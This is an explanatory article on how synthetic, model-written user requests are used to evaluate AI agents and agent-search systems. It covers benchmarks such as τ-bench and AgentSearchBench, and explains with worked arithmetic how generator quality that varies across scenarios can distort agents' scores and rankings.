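# Synthetic user requests in the evaluation of AI agents, and how they bias the scores

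## What synthetic requests are and why evaluators use them

A synthetic user request is a test request written by a language model instead of a real user. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools. Their developers use synthetic requests to measure how often an agent succeeds and to choose between agents. The score depends on the requests as well as the agent, and language models write some kinds of request better than others.

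Suppose an online household-goods shop wants to compare two customer-service agents before launching either. It has 30 logged customer messages but no record of the right response to any of them. Even with the right responses, 30 messages would be too few for a precise comparison. If one agent handled 21 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 52% to 83%. So the shop has a language model write 500 more messages and tests both agents on those.

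Each message is a *request*, such as "the kettle came with a cracked lid and I want my money back". The *label* is the correct result, which the shop uses to score the agent's work. For this request, the label is a refund for the kettle to the card used to buy it, with no other change to the account. The two agents are the *tested systems*. The model that writes the 500 messages is the *generator*. Search researchers usually call the generated messages synthetic queries, and some authors call them pseudo-requests. If the shop has another model read each conversation and decide whether the agent did well, that model is the *judge*. A *scenario* is a group of requests of one kind, such as refunds, changes of address or complaints in Portuguese. A generator that writes the opening message and then answers the agent turn by turn is a *user simulator*.

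Perhaps 20 of the shop's 30 messages are about refunds and one is in Portuguese. The generator then has many examples to imitate when it writes refund requests, but only one when it writes requests in Portuguese.

### Why real, labelled requests are scarce

The shop's position is common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with 20 case studies of deployed agents, found that 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, meaning no curated tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. These methods all need users, and a product has none before launch. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues called this a "classic chicken-and-egg problem" in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), because developers need a working prototype to collect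 dialogues, but need dialogues to train and test the prototype. Sometimes the product category is also too new for existing tests to fit. *SSR* (2026) is a system that finds a suitable agent in a large registry. Its developers found no public benchmark for that job, so they built a synthetic one.

Even when logs exist, the evaluator may not be allowed to see them. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) gives emails and travel details as examples of data that privacy rules keep out of agent tests. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a monograph by Krisztian Balog and ChengXiang Zhai, identifies the same problem with medical records and company-internal search. A simulation lets a team evaluate a system for such settings without reading anyone's records, but according to the monograph, someone with access must still check the simulation against the real data.

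Collecting and labelling data can also be slow and expensive. Two of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production*, one automating insurance approvals for clinicians and one helping engineers sort software incidents, spent months on it. Another team builds voice agents around each client's own tools and local phrasing, so no standard benchmark fits its work. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people building products on language models, cites earlier studies in which teams found manual labelling prohibitively expensive.

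Rare requests remain rare in a usage log even as it grows. Balog and Zhai (2025) observe in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* that even a major commercial search engine's log covers only part of what people might want. Practitioners add synthetic outliers to cover the missing cases. This is reasonable, but these are the cases where evaluators have the least real data to check the generated requests against.

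Language coverage is another gap. About 19% of the world's population speaks English, but Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Multilingual* that the leading end-to-end benchmarks for voice agents covered only English. They built versions in five more languages and had native speakers review the rules, the voices and sample calls for each. Agents completed about as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but their completion rate was 14.7 percentage points lower in Korean and 8.4 lower in Mandarin, which an English-only test would have missed. All five languages have at least tens of millions of speakers, and cost still kept the team from adding others.

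Evaluators with plenty of logs also use simulated users, because a logged conversation has no answer when a new agent asks a question the old one never asked. Real people could answer, but they get tired and learn as they go, so an evaluator can't test two agents on the same person under equal conditions. A simulator can start each conversation without fatigue or memory of the last one, and no customer has to deal with an unfinished product.

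### τ-bench

Much of the evidence about agents concerns one benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail tasks come with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, tools for reading and changing that database, and a policy document for the agent to follow.

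In each task, a language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The model opens the conversation and answers the agent's messages, but it doesn't see the agent's tool calls. When the model sends a stop signal, a program computes the score.

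That score is the product of two factors, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database ends in exactly the expected state. For Mei Davis, this means that the bottle is returned, the refund goes to the right credit card, and nothing else changes. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 despite a fault, because the score doesn't depend on how the conversation reaches this result. For example, the agent might process a return without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires.

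Comparing end states works only if each instruction allows a single correct end state. To ensure this, the team wrote each instruction by hand, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, reworded the instruction and tried again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every one with a success rate at or near zero. People therefore decided what the customers in τ-bench want, and the language model supplies only the wording of their requests.

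Because both models vary their wording between runs, the benchmark also measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. This is then averaged over all tasks. On retail tasks, GPT-4o had about a 61% chance of succeeding in a single attempt and about a 25% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of eight successes would have been only about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). The 61% average therefore combines tasks that the agent nearly always solved with tasks that it nearly always failed.

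Those scores are now out of date, and the benchmark has successors. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. A program assembles the telecom tasks from small parts, and the benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 resulting combinations. The paper also reports the simulator's error rate, which was 40% in retail and 16% in telecom, with critical errors at 12% and 6%. On 18 March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, with a banking domain and live voice. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports scores of about 85% for text agents with reasoning and lists corrections to the original tasks, many of them made after outside audits found wrong expected actions. Researchers still use the 2024 tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave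 some of them to people and found that simulated users were an unreliable substitute for human ones.

### Request, label and judgement

Those wrong expected actions were errors in the labels, so an agent could act correctly for a realistic customer and still be marked wrong. A model can supply the request, the label or the judgement, and tests differ in which of these they take from a model.

| Test | Who supplies the request | Who supplies the label | Who or what judges |
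|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues | People set the goal, a language model words it | People | A fixed rule |
| Telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues | A program sets the goal, a language model words it | A program | A fixed rule |
| *SAGE*, a customer-service simulator | A language model | No fixed label; the company's documents serve as reference | A language model |

Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the simulator in *SAGE* because data from human users is "often scarce, proprietary, or expensive to obtain". The simulator takes a list of what an agent is supposed to do and creates customers with matching goals. A judge then scores each of the agent's replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and scores below 2 count as errors. Human experts found real faults in 47 of 50 low-scoring replies they sampled, and in four of 50 high-scoring ones. The judge is therefore decent,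 but when a setup like this finds more faults than another, as *SAGE* did, we can't tell from the count alone whether the customers tested the agent more thoroughly or the judge reacted to the style of the conversations.

A search experiment shows that changing the labels can greatly change the results even when the requests stay the same. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) had language models write queries from passages of text and ran 31 search systems on them. When professional assessors labeled how relevant passages were to each query, the synthetic queries put the systems in nearly the same order as real queries did. The reported correlation works out to 43 reversed pairs of systems out of a possible 465. The team then tried a shortcut, counting only the passage from which the model had written the query as relevant. This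 reversed 196 pairs, not far from what a random order would produce.

Distortion from synthetic requests is therefore a separate problem from bad labels and biased judges. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) examines synthetic queries and synthetic relevance judgements separately. But many experiments change the requests together with the labels or judges, so a discussion of the requests in those experiments has to cover the labels or judges too.

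### A wrong score and a wrong ranking

The shop could want two different things from its 500 synthetic messages. It may need to know whether an agent is good enough to launch, which depends on the absolute score, or it may only need to know which agent is better, which depends on the ranking. A test can get either one wrong without the other:

| | Real users | Synthetic test 1 | Synthetic test 2 |
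|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 85% | 68% |
| Agent B | 60% | 75% | 69% |

The first test overstates both agents' scores by 15 points but still ranks the agents correctly. A shop that required 80% before launch would wrongly release agent A based on this test. The second test is much more accurate for both agents, with errors of 2 and 9 points in opposite directions, but it ranks the wrong agent first. An error that both agents share cancels when the shop subtracts one score from the other. The ranking reverses when the difference between the two errors exceeds the real gap between the agents, and here that difference is 11 points and the real gap is 10.

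With more than two systems, researchers use a *rank correlation* to summarise how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when both tests put the systems in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the number of pairs of systems on which the tests agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For Rahmani and colleagues' synthetic queries with assessors' labels, that is (422 − 43) / 465, or 0.815. With the shortcut labels, tau falls to 0.157. Spearman's correlation, also common, is based on the difference between each system's positions in the two rankings.

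A tau of 0.8 may be reassuring for a broad survey of systems, but it is less so for somebody choosing between two. Tau weighs every pair equally, so a test can have a high correlation because it separates strong systems from weak ones, yet still swap the top two, which are often the only two a buyer is considering. Rank correlation also doesn't show whether the scores themselves are accurate. In that same search experiment, systems of every type scored higher on the synthetic test collections than on real queries, even though their order largely held. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the average gap in success rates separately from the Spearman correlation between the rankings when they compare a synthetic test with a real one.

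### Where the practice came from

Search researchers have long cared more about relative order than absolute scores. Their standard tool is the test collection, a fixed set of documents and queries with relevance labels. Researchers made up many of the queries in public collections because search companies keep their logs private. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) traces pseudo-queries to a 1973 study, and the first proposal to evaluate systems with simulated queries to 1990. Balog and Zhai regard every test collection as a simple user simulation that doesn't specify who the user is.

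Researchers also developed synthetic users to test spoken dialogue systems. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed one whose next action depended only on the system's last action. Its answers fitted the previous turn but often made no sense in the conversation as a whole. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young trained that model and two later ones on real travel-booking dialogues. Simple statistics could still distinguish the synthetic dialogues from the real ones, and none of the models reproduced the variety of human behaviour.

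Two years later, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built a simulator that stores a goal and a stack of things the user has yet to say. The goal might be to get the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. If the system proposes a wine bar, a rule puts an objection on top of the stack. The designers set the probabilities by hand, without any dialogue data. This method was crude, but it was enough to train a dialogue system that found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 conversations with real people.

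Simulators of this kind chose from a short menu of abstract actions, such as "inform: type = bar". A language model instead writes full sentences, on any subject, without anyone first collecting dialogues or writing rules. Balog and Zhai see the opposite weakness in these newer simulators. Designers struggle to hold them to human limits, because a language model does not get tired or run short of memory as a customer does.

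## How language models and embedding models produce test requests

The household-goods shop could ask a language model for 500 customer messages. Without more information, the model would write for an average shop, so evaluators usually give it material such as an agent's documentation, a right answer chosen in advance, or a description of a customer and what that customer wants. Some benchmarks start instead from a graph of company policies or a sequence of tool calls. In every case, the evaluator then has to discard bad requests and label the rest. Quality can differ between scenarios at any of these steps.

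Several of the methods come from *agent search*, the task of searching a large catalogue for an agent that can handle a given request. In these cases, the system being tested is the search system, and the label specifies which agents are suitable.

### From an agent's documentation

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli et al., 2026) collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms such as the GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace. Each entry contains what the platform publishes about the agent, including a description, category tags and sample questions. For example, the entry for JAVA Code Guide describes an assistant for coding standards and suggests asking it to review a snippet of code.

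GPT-5.2 reads an entry and writes a request concrete enough for an agent to attempt. One request is for a mind map of a particular *Nature* article, for a graduate student writing a quick briefing.

The team runs agents on each request to find out which are suitable, rather than assuming that the agent behind the documentation is the right answer. Running thousands of agents on every request would cost too much, so the team first picks 20 candidates with three search methods: BM25, which matches words; BGE, a text-embedding model; and ToolRet, a model trained to find software tools. It rescales the methods' scores to a common range and ranks the agents by the weighted sum. The top 20 attempt the request, and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 marking the agent as suitable. The judge's verdicts were 96.67% accurate on 500 answers that people also assessed. The team then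 drops every request that all the agents handled well or that none did.

These steps yielded 2,452 requests for a single agent. Another 500 combine two to four smaller requests, and a model checks that the combined text still implies each part. One asks for a two-week productivity plan, a Mediterranean meal plan with drink pairings, and a week of English grammar drills. Few people would ask for all of that in one message.

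The benchmark also has 259 broad task descriptions, because people often start with a vaguer goal. The generator writes each description from a cluster of related requests. One example is "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources." No agent can carry that out as it stands, so a judge rates 100 concrete requests against the description on five criteria and keeps the best two on each, ten in total. An agent's suitability for the description depends on how many of the ten it completes.

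The unevenness starts with the documentation, which varies in style and detail between agents. When an entry is only one line long, GPT-5.2 has little to build a request from. The filter then removes any scenario in which every candidate fails, although users will still make such requests. The team also discards outliers before writing the broad descriptions, so an unusual subject may have no description.

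Writing a request from documentation may also make it resemble the documentation. To check the benchmark, Wu and colleagues ran several search systems on 200 questions from two existing benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and Finance Agent Benchmark (financial research tasks). The people who wrote those questions did not work from any agent's documentation. The scores below are NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as suitable agents appear nearer the top of the first five results.

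| Search system | Synthetic single-agent requests | Humanity's Last Exam | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.330 | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| BM25 | 0.297 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| ToolRet | 0.283 | 0.194 | 0.147 |
| ColBERT v2 | 0.275 | 0.066 | 0.043 |
| SPLADE v2 | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.125 |

The team concludes that the synthetic requests preserve the relative order of the methods. That's true of BGE and ToolRet, which stay near the top, but BM25 ranks second of the six on synthetic requests and fifth on both sets of existing questions. The synthetic results come from searches over the agents' full documentation, but BM25 also beat ColBERT and E5-Mistral when the searches covered only short descriptions. A likely reason is that GPT-5.2 reused the vocabulary of the documents it was reading, which helps a system that matches words. The comparison isn't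 ideal, since exam questions are unlike what people type when looking for an agent.

The labels also favour BM25, BGE and ToolRet, the three search methods that pick the candidate agents. If none of them picks a suitable agent, that agent never runs, and a system that finds it gets no credit. All three are also among the 13 systems that the benchmark tests, and each came first within its own family on the executable requests, though they may simply be the best of their kind.

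### From an answer chosen in advance

*AgentSearchBench* needed 66,740 agent runs to produce its labels. Choosing the right answer first and then writing a request to fit it takes much less work.

A program builds SSR-AgentBench, the benchmark that accompanies *SSR*. From a list of 24 subject domains and 144 skills, it generates 850 Agent Cards, which are machine-readable descriptions of what an agent can do. It then adds 150 "capability twins", which share a card's specialty but differ in operational details. Finally, it produces 250 English requests, each stating the skill and operational requirements of one card. No other card has the same combination of attributes, so that card is certain to be the correct label, and nobody has to run an agent to check.

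SSR included the right card among at most ten candidates for every request, in catalogues of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. If one system scores 100% on a test, the test can't show whether another system is better. SSR finds cards by matching words, and the requests come from the same attributes as the cards, so the requests and cards probably share many words.

The developers also tested SSR on MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions and text passages. In catalogues of 1,000 passages, with 20 candidates allowed, it found a relevant passage for 98% of 200 questions. When it had to search all 8.8 million passages and could return only ten, its recall fell to 34%, compared with 39% for BM25. Much of that drop must come from the size of the collection, not the wording of the questions. Still, the harder test showed that BM25 was the better search method, which a perfect score on the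 synthetic requests could not have shown. SSR-AgentBench suits its main purpose, measuring how cost and delay grow with the catalogue, but its developers acknowledge that a real catalogue may contain several agents that could do the job, while the benchmark counts only one.

The quality of requests produced with this method depends on the list of skills and the template. A skill missing from the list never appears in the requests. A request that spells out all its requirements may be normal in one domain and strange in another.

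In *AgentRec*, Park and Zhang (2025) also chose the answers first, but they had a language model write the requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,250 one-sentence requests for each of eight agents, including agents for cooking, maths, health and fitness. Each request's label is the agent it was written for. To get more variety, they sampled each token (a word or part of a word) from the 50 most likely and penalised repetition. They then removed near-copies with MinHash, a fast method for finding texts that overlap heavily. Llama models smaller than this one struggled to write coherent sentences.

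One agent recommender turns a new request into a vector with a text-embedding model and compares it with 1,000 stored requests for each agent. It averages the similarities for each agent, giving the closest matches far more weight, and recommends the agent with the highest average. Its recommendation was correct for 92.2% of 2,000 held-out requests. But Llama wrote both the stored and the held-out requests, so the score measures how well the recommender matches Llama's requests to agents. People may write different requests for a cooking agent, for example, than Llama does.

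Park and Zhang preferred their recommender to a version with different training that scored higher on the synthetic test, at 93.55%. The higher-scoring version had what they call "glaringly obvious edge cases", such as sending "how do I eat well?" to the fitness agent instead of the health agent.

Label quality differs between the eight agents. A request for a recipe clearly belongs to the cooking agent, but a request about losing weight could have come from the health prompts or the fitness prompts, and its label depends on which. The frequencies are also artificial. Every agent has the same number of requests, and removing near-copies hides which requests people would make often. Park and Zhang note that one difficult request might be much more common in practice than many easy ones, but they had no usage data to check this.

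### From a persona and a goal

Testing an agent that asks the user questions requires a whole scenario, not just a one-sentence request. The simulator that Shea and colleagues built for customer-service agents puts one together in several steps.

1. A language model turns each item on the company's list of agent tasks into a customer's goal, such as comparing two products, and the simulator works through all the goals in turn.
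2. For each goal, a language model picks the relevant kind of company material, such as the FAQ or the product catalogue. A clustering algorithm narrows this down to a group of related items, and the simulator draws one that it hasn't used yet.
3. The simulator assembles a customer from a list of attributes, including personality, age, budget and authority to make purchases. Some have preset values. For others, such as the customer's employer, a language model invents values that fit the company material.
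4. A language model checks whether the attributes are compatible. For example, it should reject a returning customer who is also a new sales lead, and a cleaning firm named Caesars Entertainment.
5. A language model rewrites the attributes as a short biography. A template combines the biography with the goal, the company material and some rules of behaviour.

Under those rules, the simulated customer writes one short line at a time, reveals only what the current step needs, makes occasional typos and doesn't invent an order number. The conversation ends at a stop signal, as in τ-bench, or at a turn limit.

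One of the published biographies describes Zara Khan, a 32-year-old male event coordinator in Karachi with a "democratic" political affiliation. Zara is usually a woman's name, and the affiliation looks like an American party label. This may not matter to a robotics company testing its sales agent, but it suggests that the compatibility check misses some inconsistencies, and may miss more of them for customers far from the generator's usual subject matter.

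The team tested the simulator without the company documents and, separately, without the business-specific customer attributes to see what each contributed. Without the documents, the simulated customer asked how suitable a drinks-serving robot was for farm work. With both, it asked how long a delivery robot takes to charge, and the agent answered three hours when the correct answer was five and a half. The full simulator exposed an average of 38.6 distinct faults in 150 conversations, compared with 13.6 without the documents.

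The team also took a year of logged conversations between real customers and the same agent, and sampled 150 that were in English and 3 to 15 turns long. The same procedure found 14 faults in them. Shea and colleagues suggest that simulation may expose faults better than real conversations do. They may be right, and that's useful to a developer who wants a list of things to repair. But it also means that the simulated requests weren't a typical sample of what customers ask, so the fault count is a poor guide to how well the agent serves them. A synthetic test can also come very close to the real count with unrealistic requests. The version without documents did, yet annotators rated its customers the least human-like, at 2.20 out of 3, compared with 2.58 for the full simulator and 2.90 for real people.

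The quality of these requests varies with the company's material and with the attributes. Questions are specific when a product has a detailed data sheet and vague when it has only two lines in the catalogue. A language model generates some of the attributes instead of sampling them from the real customer base. The team warns that this may over-represent majority groups, and that a model playing a member of a minority may fall back on stereotypes.

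### Choosing existing questions by their embeddings

A text-embedding model can't write any of this. It takes in a text and returns a list of numbers, called a vector. The model that Park and Zhang started from, all-mpnet-base-v2, returns 768 numbers. Training places texts of similar meaning close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

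The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An evaluator can use this measure to search existing texts for suitable requests.

*MixEval* (2024) uses embeddings to build a general test of language models. It aims to combine questions that resemble what people ask online with the reliable answers of standard benchmarks. It takes real queries from web pages, embeds them with all-mpnet-base-v2, and finds the most similar questions in a pool of benchmarks. This produced a test of 4,000 questions and a harder one of 1,000. The web queries determine which subjects come up and how often, while the benchmarks supply the wording and labels. A shop could search public data for refund questions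 in a similar way, using its agent's description as the query.

*MixEval-X* (2024), which extends the method to images and other media, describes how the real queries were found. Vicuna 33B, an open model, picked out about 20,000 likely queries from a crawl of the web, and GPT-4 labelled them more accurately as queries or non-queries. After training on those labels, Vicuna found 2 million queries, with precision above 98% and recall above 99% on the developers' own tests.

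The search for a match is the weak step because it always returns the nearest question, even if that question isn't similar. If the pool has no complaints in Portuguese, the closest match for one may be a complaint in English or a Portuguese exam question about something else. The evaluator can set a minimum similarity, but then the Portuguese scenario gets no question.

*AgentSelect* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused existing data on a larger scale, converting more than 40 sources into 251,103 pairs of a query and a suitable agent. An agent here is a language model, a set of tools, or both, and the origin of the labels differs among these three types.

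| Kind of agent | Queries | Agents | What makes an agent a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 23,073 | 231 | A high rank in published test results |
| Tools only | 76,197 | 47,949 | It has the tools that the source benchmark gives for the query |
| Language model with tools | 11,909 | 59,541 | Search models trained on the other two groups chose its parts for the query |

For some of the language models, only one overall score per benchmark was available. The team used a text-embedding model, KaLM-v2.5, to sort each benchmark's queries into clusters, and took typical queries from every cluster so that the sample would cover all subjects. They then gave each chosen query the benchmark's overall ranking of models. A model that is excellent on average but poor at chemistry therefore counts as a correct answer for the chemistry queries too. The sample covers the scenarios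 evenly, but the labels are less accurate in any scenario where the models rank differently than they do overall.

Reused queries also reflect the purpose they were originally written for. In the data from leaderboards that gave results for each query, more than 75% of the queries come from the benchmarks MMLU and BBH, which test knowledge and reasoning. One query in the collection begins "not True and True is", which no one would type when looking for an agent.

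For the agents that combine a model with tools, a judge checked that each combination was plausible, but nobody ran the agents to create the labels. Shi and colleagues later ran five agents on each of 200 of these queries, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Their recommender's first choice was the best of the five 36% of the time, compared with 24% for a random order, and the rank correlation was 0.225. All five agents came from the recommender's list of top candidates, which makes them hard to rank, but the agreement is still weak for a recommender that did very well on the benchmark's own labels.

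### Vectors as queries, and the circular case

An evaluator can also use a vector as the query instead of text. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) compares text-embedding models this way, though its subject is scientific documents, not agents. The evaluation uses 5,000 documents as queries and searches for the documents with the most similar vectors. A result counts as relevant if it shares at least one subject heading with the query document. This method needs no generator or judge and is a fair test of whether an embedding model groups documents by subject, but it doesn't involve any user requests.

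Applied carelessly to agents, the method becomes circular. Suppose that the shop has several specialised agents and a search system that sends each message to one of them. To test the system, an evaluator embeds every agent's description and uses those vectors as the queries. If the search system uses the same embedding model, its index already contains exactly these vectors. The similarity between a vector and itself is

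cos(v, v) = (v · v) / (|v| |v|) = 1

No agent can score higher than 1, so each query retrieves its own agent and the system gets a perfect score. The test involves no real customers, and the system would get the same score with an embedding model that assigned a random vector to each description, as long as no two vectors were alike.

An example with two-number vectors shows how far the score can be from real performance. Suppose the refunds agent's description has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the delivery agent's description has (1, 0). In the circular test, the refunds query has a similarity of 1 with the refunds agent and 0.6 with the delivery agent, so the system passes. Then a customer writes that a kettle came with a cracked lid and she wants her money back. The embedding model gives most weight to the kettle's arrival and returns (0.96, 0.28). Her message has a similarity of 0.80 with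 the refunds agent and 0.96 with the delivery agent, so the system wrongly sends her to the delivery agent.

Using the description's text as the request, instead of its vector, doesn't help, because every embedding model would give the request and the description the same vector, and all the systems under test would get full marks. Paraphrasing the description with a language model helps only to the extent that the paraphrase differs from the original. The requests in *AgentSearchBench* differ from the documentation much more than a paraphrase would, but BM25's results suggest that some overlap in wording remains.

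A milder version of the problem arises when the embedding model that picks existing questions for an agent is also used by a search system being tested. The model's similarity score for a question can be written as *t* + *e*, where *t* is how well the question suits the agent and *e* is the model's error. Picking the questions with the highest scores favours those with a large *t* or a large positive *e*. A search system that uses the same model repeats these errors and benefits from them. This gives it an advantage over a system with a different but equally good model, whose errors did not influence the choice of questions.

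In *AgentSelect*, KaLM-v2.5 helps to choose queries and is also one of the tested systems. Without extra training, it scored 0.62 (NDCG@10) on agents that combine a model with tools, while the two other off-the-shelf systems of this type scored 0.32 and 0.31. KaLM-v2.5 probably led because it is better at this task, not because it helped to choose the queries. It led by even more on the tools-only agents, with 0.81 against 0.43 and 0.35, and *AgentSelect* describes no selection by embeddings for those. It also only picked typical queries from each cluster, which gives it less of an advantage than matching queries to agents would.

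### Decoding vectors and removing near-duplicates

A second model, called a decoder, could turn a vector back into text. The evaluator would train it on pairs of texts and their vectors until it could write a sentence whose embedding lies close to a given vector. The evaluator could then choose vectors to fill gaps in the logged messages. If the shop's logs have a gap between refunds and delivery complaints, a vector halfway between the two might decode into a message about a late parcel that the customer no longer wants. The message would still need a label, because its vector doesn't determine what the agent should do. The decoder's sentences would probably be worst in these gaps, because it would have seen the fewest examples there.

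Evaluators can also use embeddings to remove near-duplicates from a set of requests that a language model has already written. They compute the similarity of every pair and delete one of the two requests if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This catches paraphrases such as "how do I return a kettle?" and "what's the way to send a kettle back?", which MinHash, the method Park and Zhang used, could miss because it compares wording. But embeddings may also put "refund my card" and "refund my gift card" very close together, although the agent must handle them differently.

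Using one similarity threshold for all scenarios can make the test more uneven. An embedding model that was trained on little Portuguese may place all Portuguese complaints near each other, and a threshold that works well in English would delete complaints that share only their language.

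## How uneven generator quality changes a score

A one-line catalogue entry, a skill missing from a list and a duplicate filter that is too strict in Portuguese all leave the test with good requests in some scenarios and few or poor ones in others. Simple arithmetic shows how this unevenness changes an agent's score and when it ranks the wrong agent first.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the household-goods shop could sort all its real messages into scenarios. Let wₛ be the share of real messages that belong to scenario s, and aₛ the agent's success rate on them. The agent's true score is

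S = Σ wₛaₛ

where Σ means the sum over all scenarios. The synthetic test has its own shares, w′ₛ, and the agent has its own success rates on it, a′ₛ, so the synthetic score is

S′ = Σ w′ₛa′ₛ

To find the error, add and subtract Σ w′ₛaₛ, the score the agent would get with the test's shares and its real success rates. This gives

S′ − S = Σ (w′ₛ − wₛ)aₛ + Σ w′ₛ(a′ₛ − aₛ)

The part with (w′ₛ − wₛ) is the mix error. If refunds make up 50% of real messages but 60% of synthetic ones, an agent that handles refunds well gets too high a score, even if every synthetic refund request is perfect.

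The part with (a′ₛ − aₛ) is the within-scenario error. It can arise because the synthetic requests in a scenario are easier or harder than the real ones, or because their labels are wrong. It also arises when a judge is less accurate in some scenarios than in others, a problem that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to correct.

Statisticians have long used such splits to explain why two populations have different averages. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the standard version, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar split to machine-learning models that perform worse on new data, to find out whether the cases have changed or whether similar cases now have different right answers.

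The size of each part depends on how the evaluator defines the scenarios. For example, *ReIn* (2026), which presents a method for helping agents recover from errors in conversation, cut τ-bench to 27 of its 50 airline tasks and 71 of its 115 retail tasks. If the scenarios are the two domains, the mix hardly changed, as the airline share fell from 30% to 28%. But the cut removed every task in which the agent should hand the customer over to a person, so if handovers are a scenario, their share fell to zero. This suited the experiment, but the remaining tasks don't penalize an agent for never handing a customer over.

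### An invented example

The shop wants to choose between agents X and Y. All the figures here are invented. A synthetic request counts as valid if a customer could plausibly have sent it and its label is correct.

| | Refunds | Delivery problems | Complaints in Portuguese | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real requests | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Agent X's success rate | 90% | 60% | 30% | 69.0% |
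| Agent Y's success rate | 80% | 65% | 55% | 70.5% |
| Valid synthetic requests | 95% | 80% | 40% | |

Y is the better agent by 1.5 points. The shop asks the generator for requests in the real proportions. We assume for now that the valid requests are exactly as hard as real ones, and that both agents fail all the invalid ones.

If the shop finds and drops the invalid requests, 79.5% of the test remains. The share of Portuguese complaints falls from 20% to about 10%, and the share of refunds rises to about 60%. X now scores about 74.9% and Y about 73.0%, so the shop picks the wrong agent. The whole error is a mix error, which adds 5.9 points to X's score and only 2.5 to Y's because X is especially weak on Portuguese complaints.

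If the shop doesn't notice the invalid requests, they stay in the test and count as failures. The test then has the right mix of scenarios, and the whole error comes from the success rates within them. On Portuguese complaints, X's success rate falls from 30% to 12% and Y's from 55% to 22%. Y loses more because it would have handled more of those requests if they had been valid. Overall, X again scores higher, with about 59.6% to Y's 58.0%.

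The two treatments produce scores about 15 points apart, but both rank the wrong agent first. Dropping the invalid requests divides each agent's score by the same number, the overall share of valid requests (59.55 / 0.795 = 74.9), so the order can't change. Trying both treatments therefore doesn't test whether the ranking is right.

Writing more requests doesn't help either. With 500 requests, each score has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so a careful shop would hesitate to act on such a small lead. With 50,000, the shop would be confident in the false conclusion that X was better.

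The ranking reverses because request quality is uneven across scenarios, not simply because it is low. If only 40% of the requests in every scenario were valid, dropping the invalid ones would give exactly the right scores. Counting them as failures would give 27.6% for X and 28.2% for Y, which are far too low but in the right order. In the original example, Y would also stay ahead if more than 71% of the Portuguese complaints were valid, instead of 40%.

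A short formula covers the case in which the shop drops the invalid requests. If vₛ is the valid share in each scenario and V is the valid share overall, then

S′ − S = Cov(vₛ, aₛ) / V

Cov is the covariance, weighted by the real shares. It is positive when the generator does best in the scenarios where the agent does best, and zero when their performance is unrelated. A generator that does worst in the same scenarios as the agent therefore makes the agent look better than it is.

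### Restoring the real shares

After dropping the invalid requests, the shop could restore each scenario's real weight, so that the few remaining Portuguese complaints count for 20% of the score. This gives the true scores of 69.0% and 70.5%, but only if the remaining requests are as hard as real ones.

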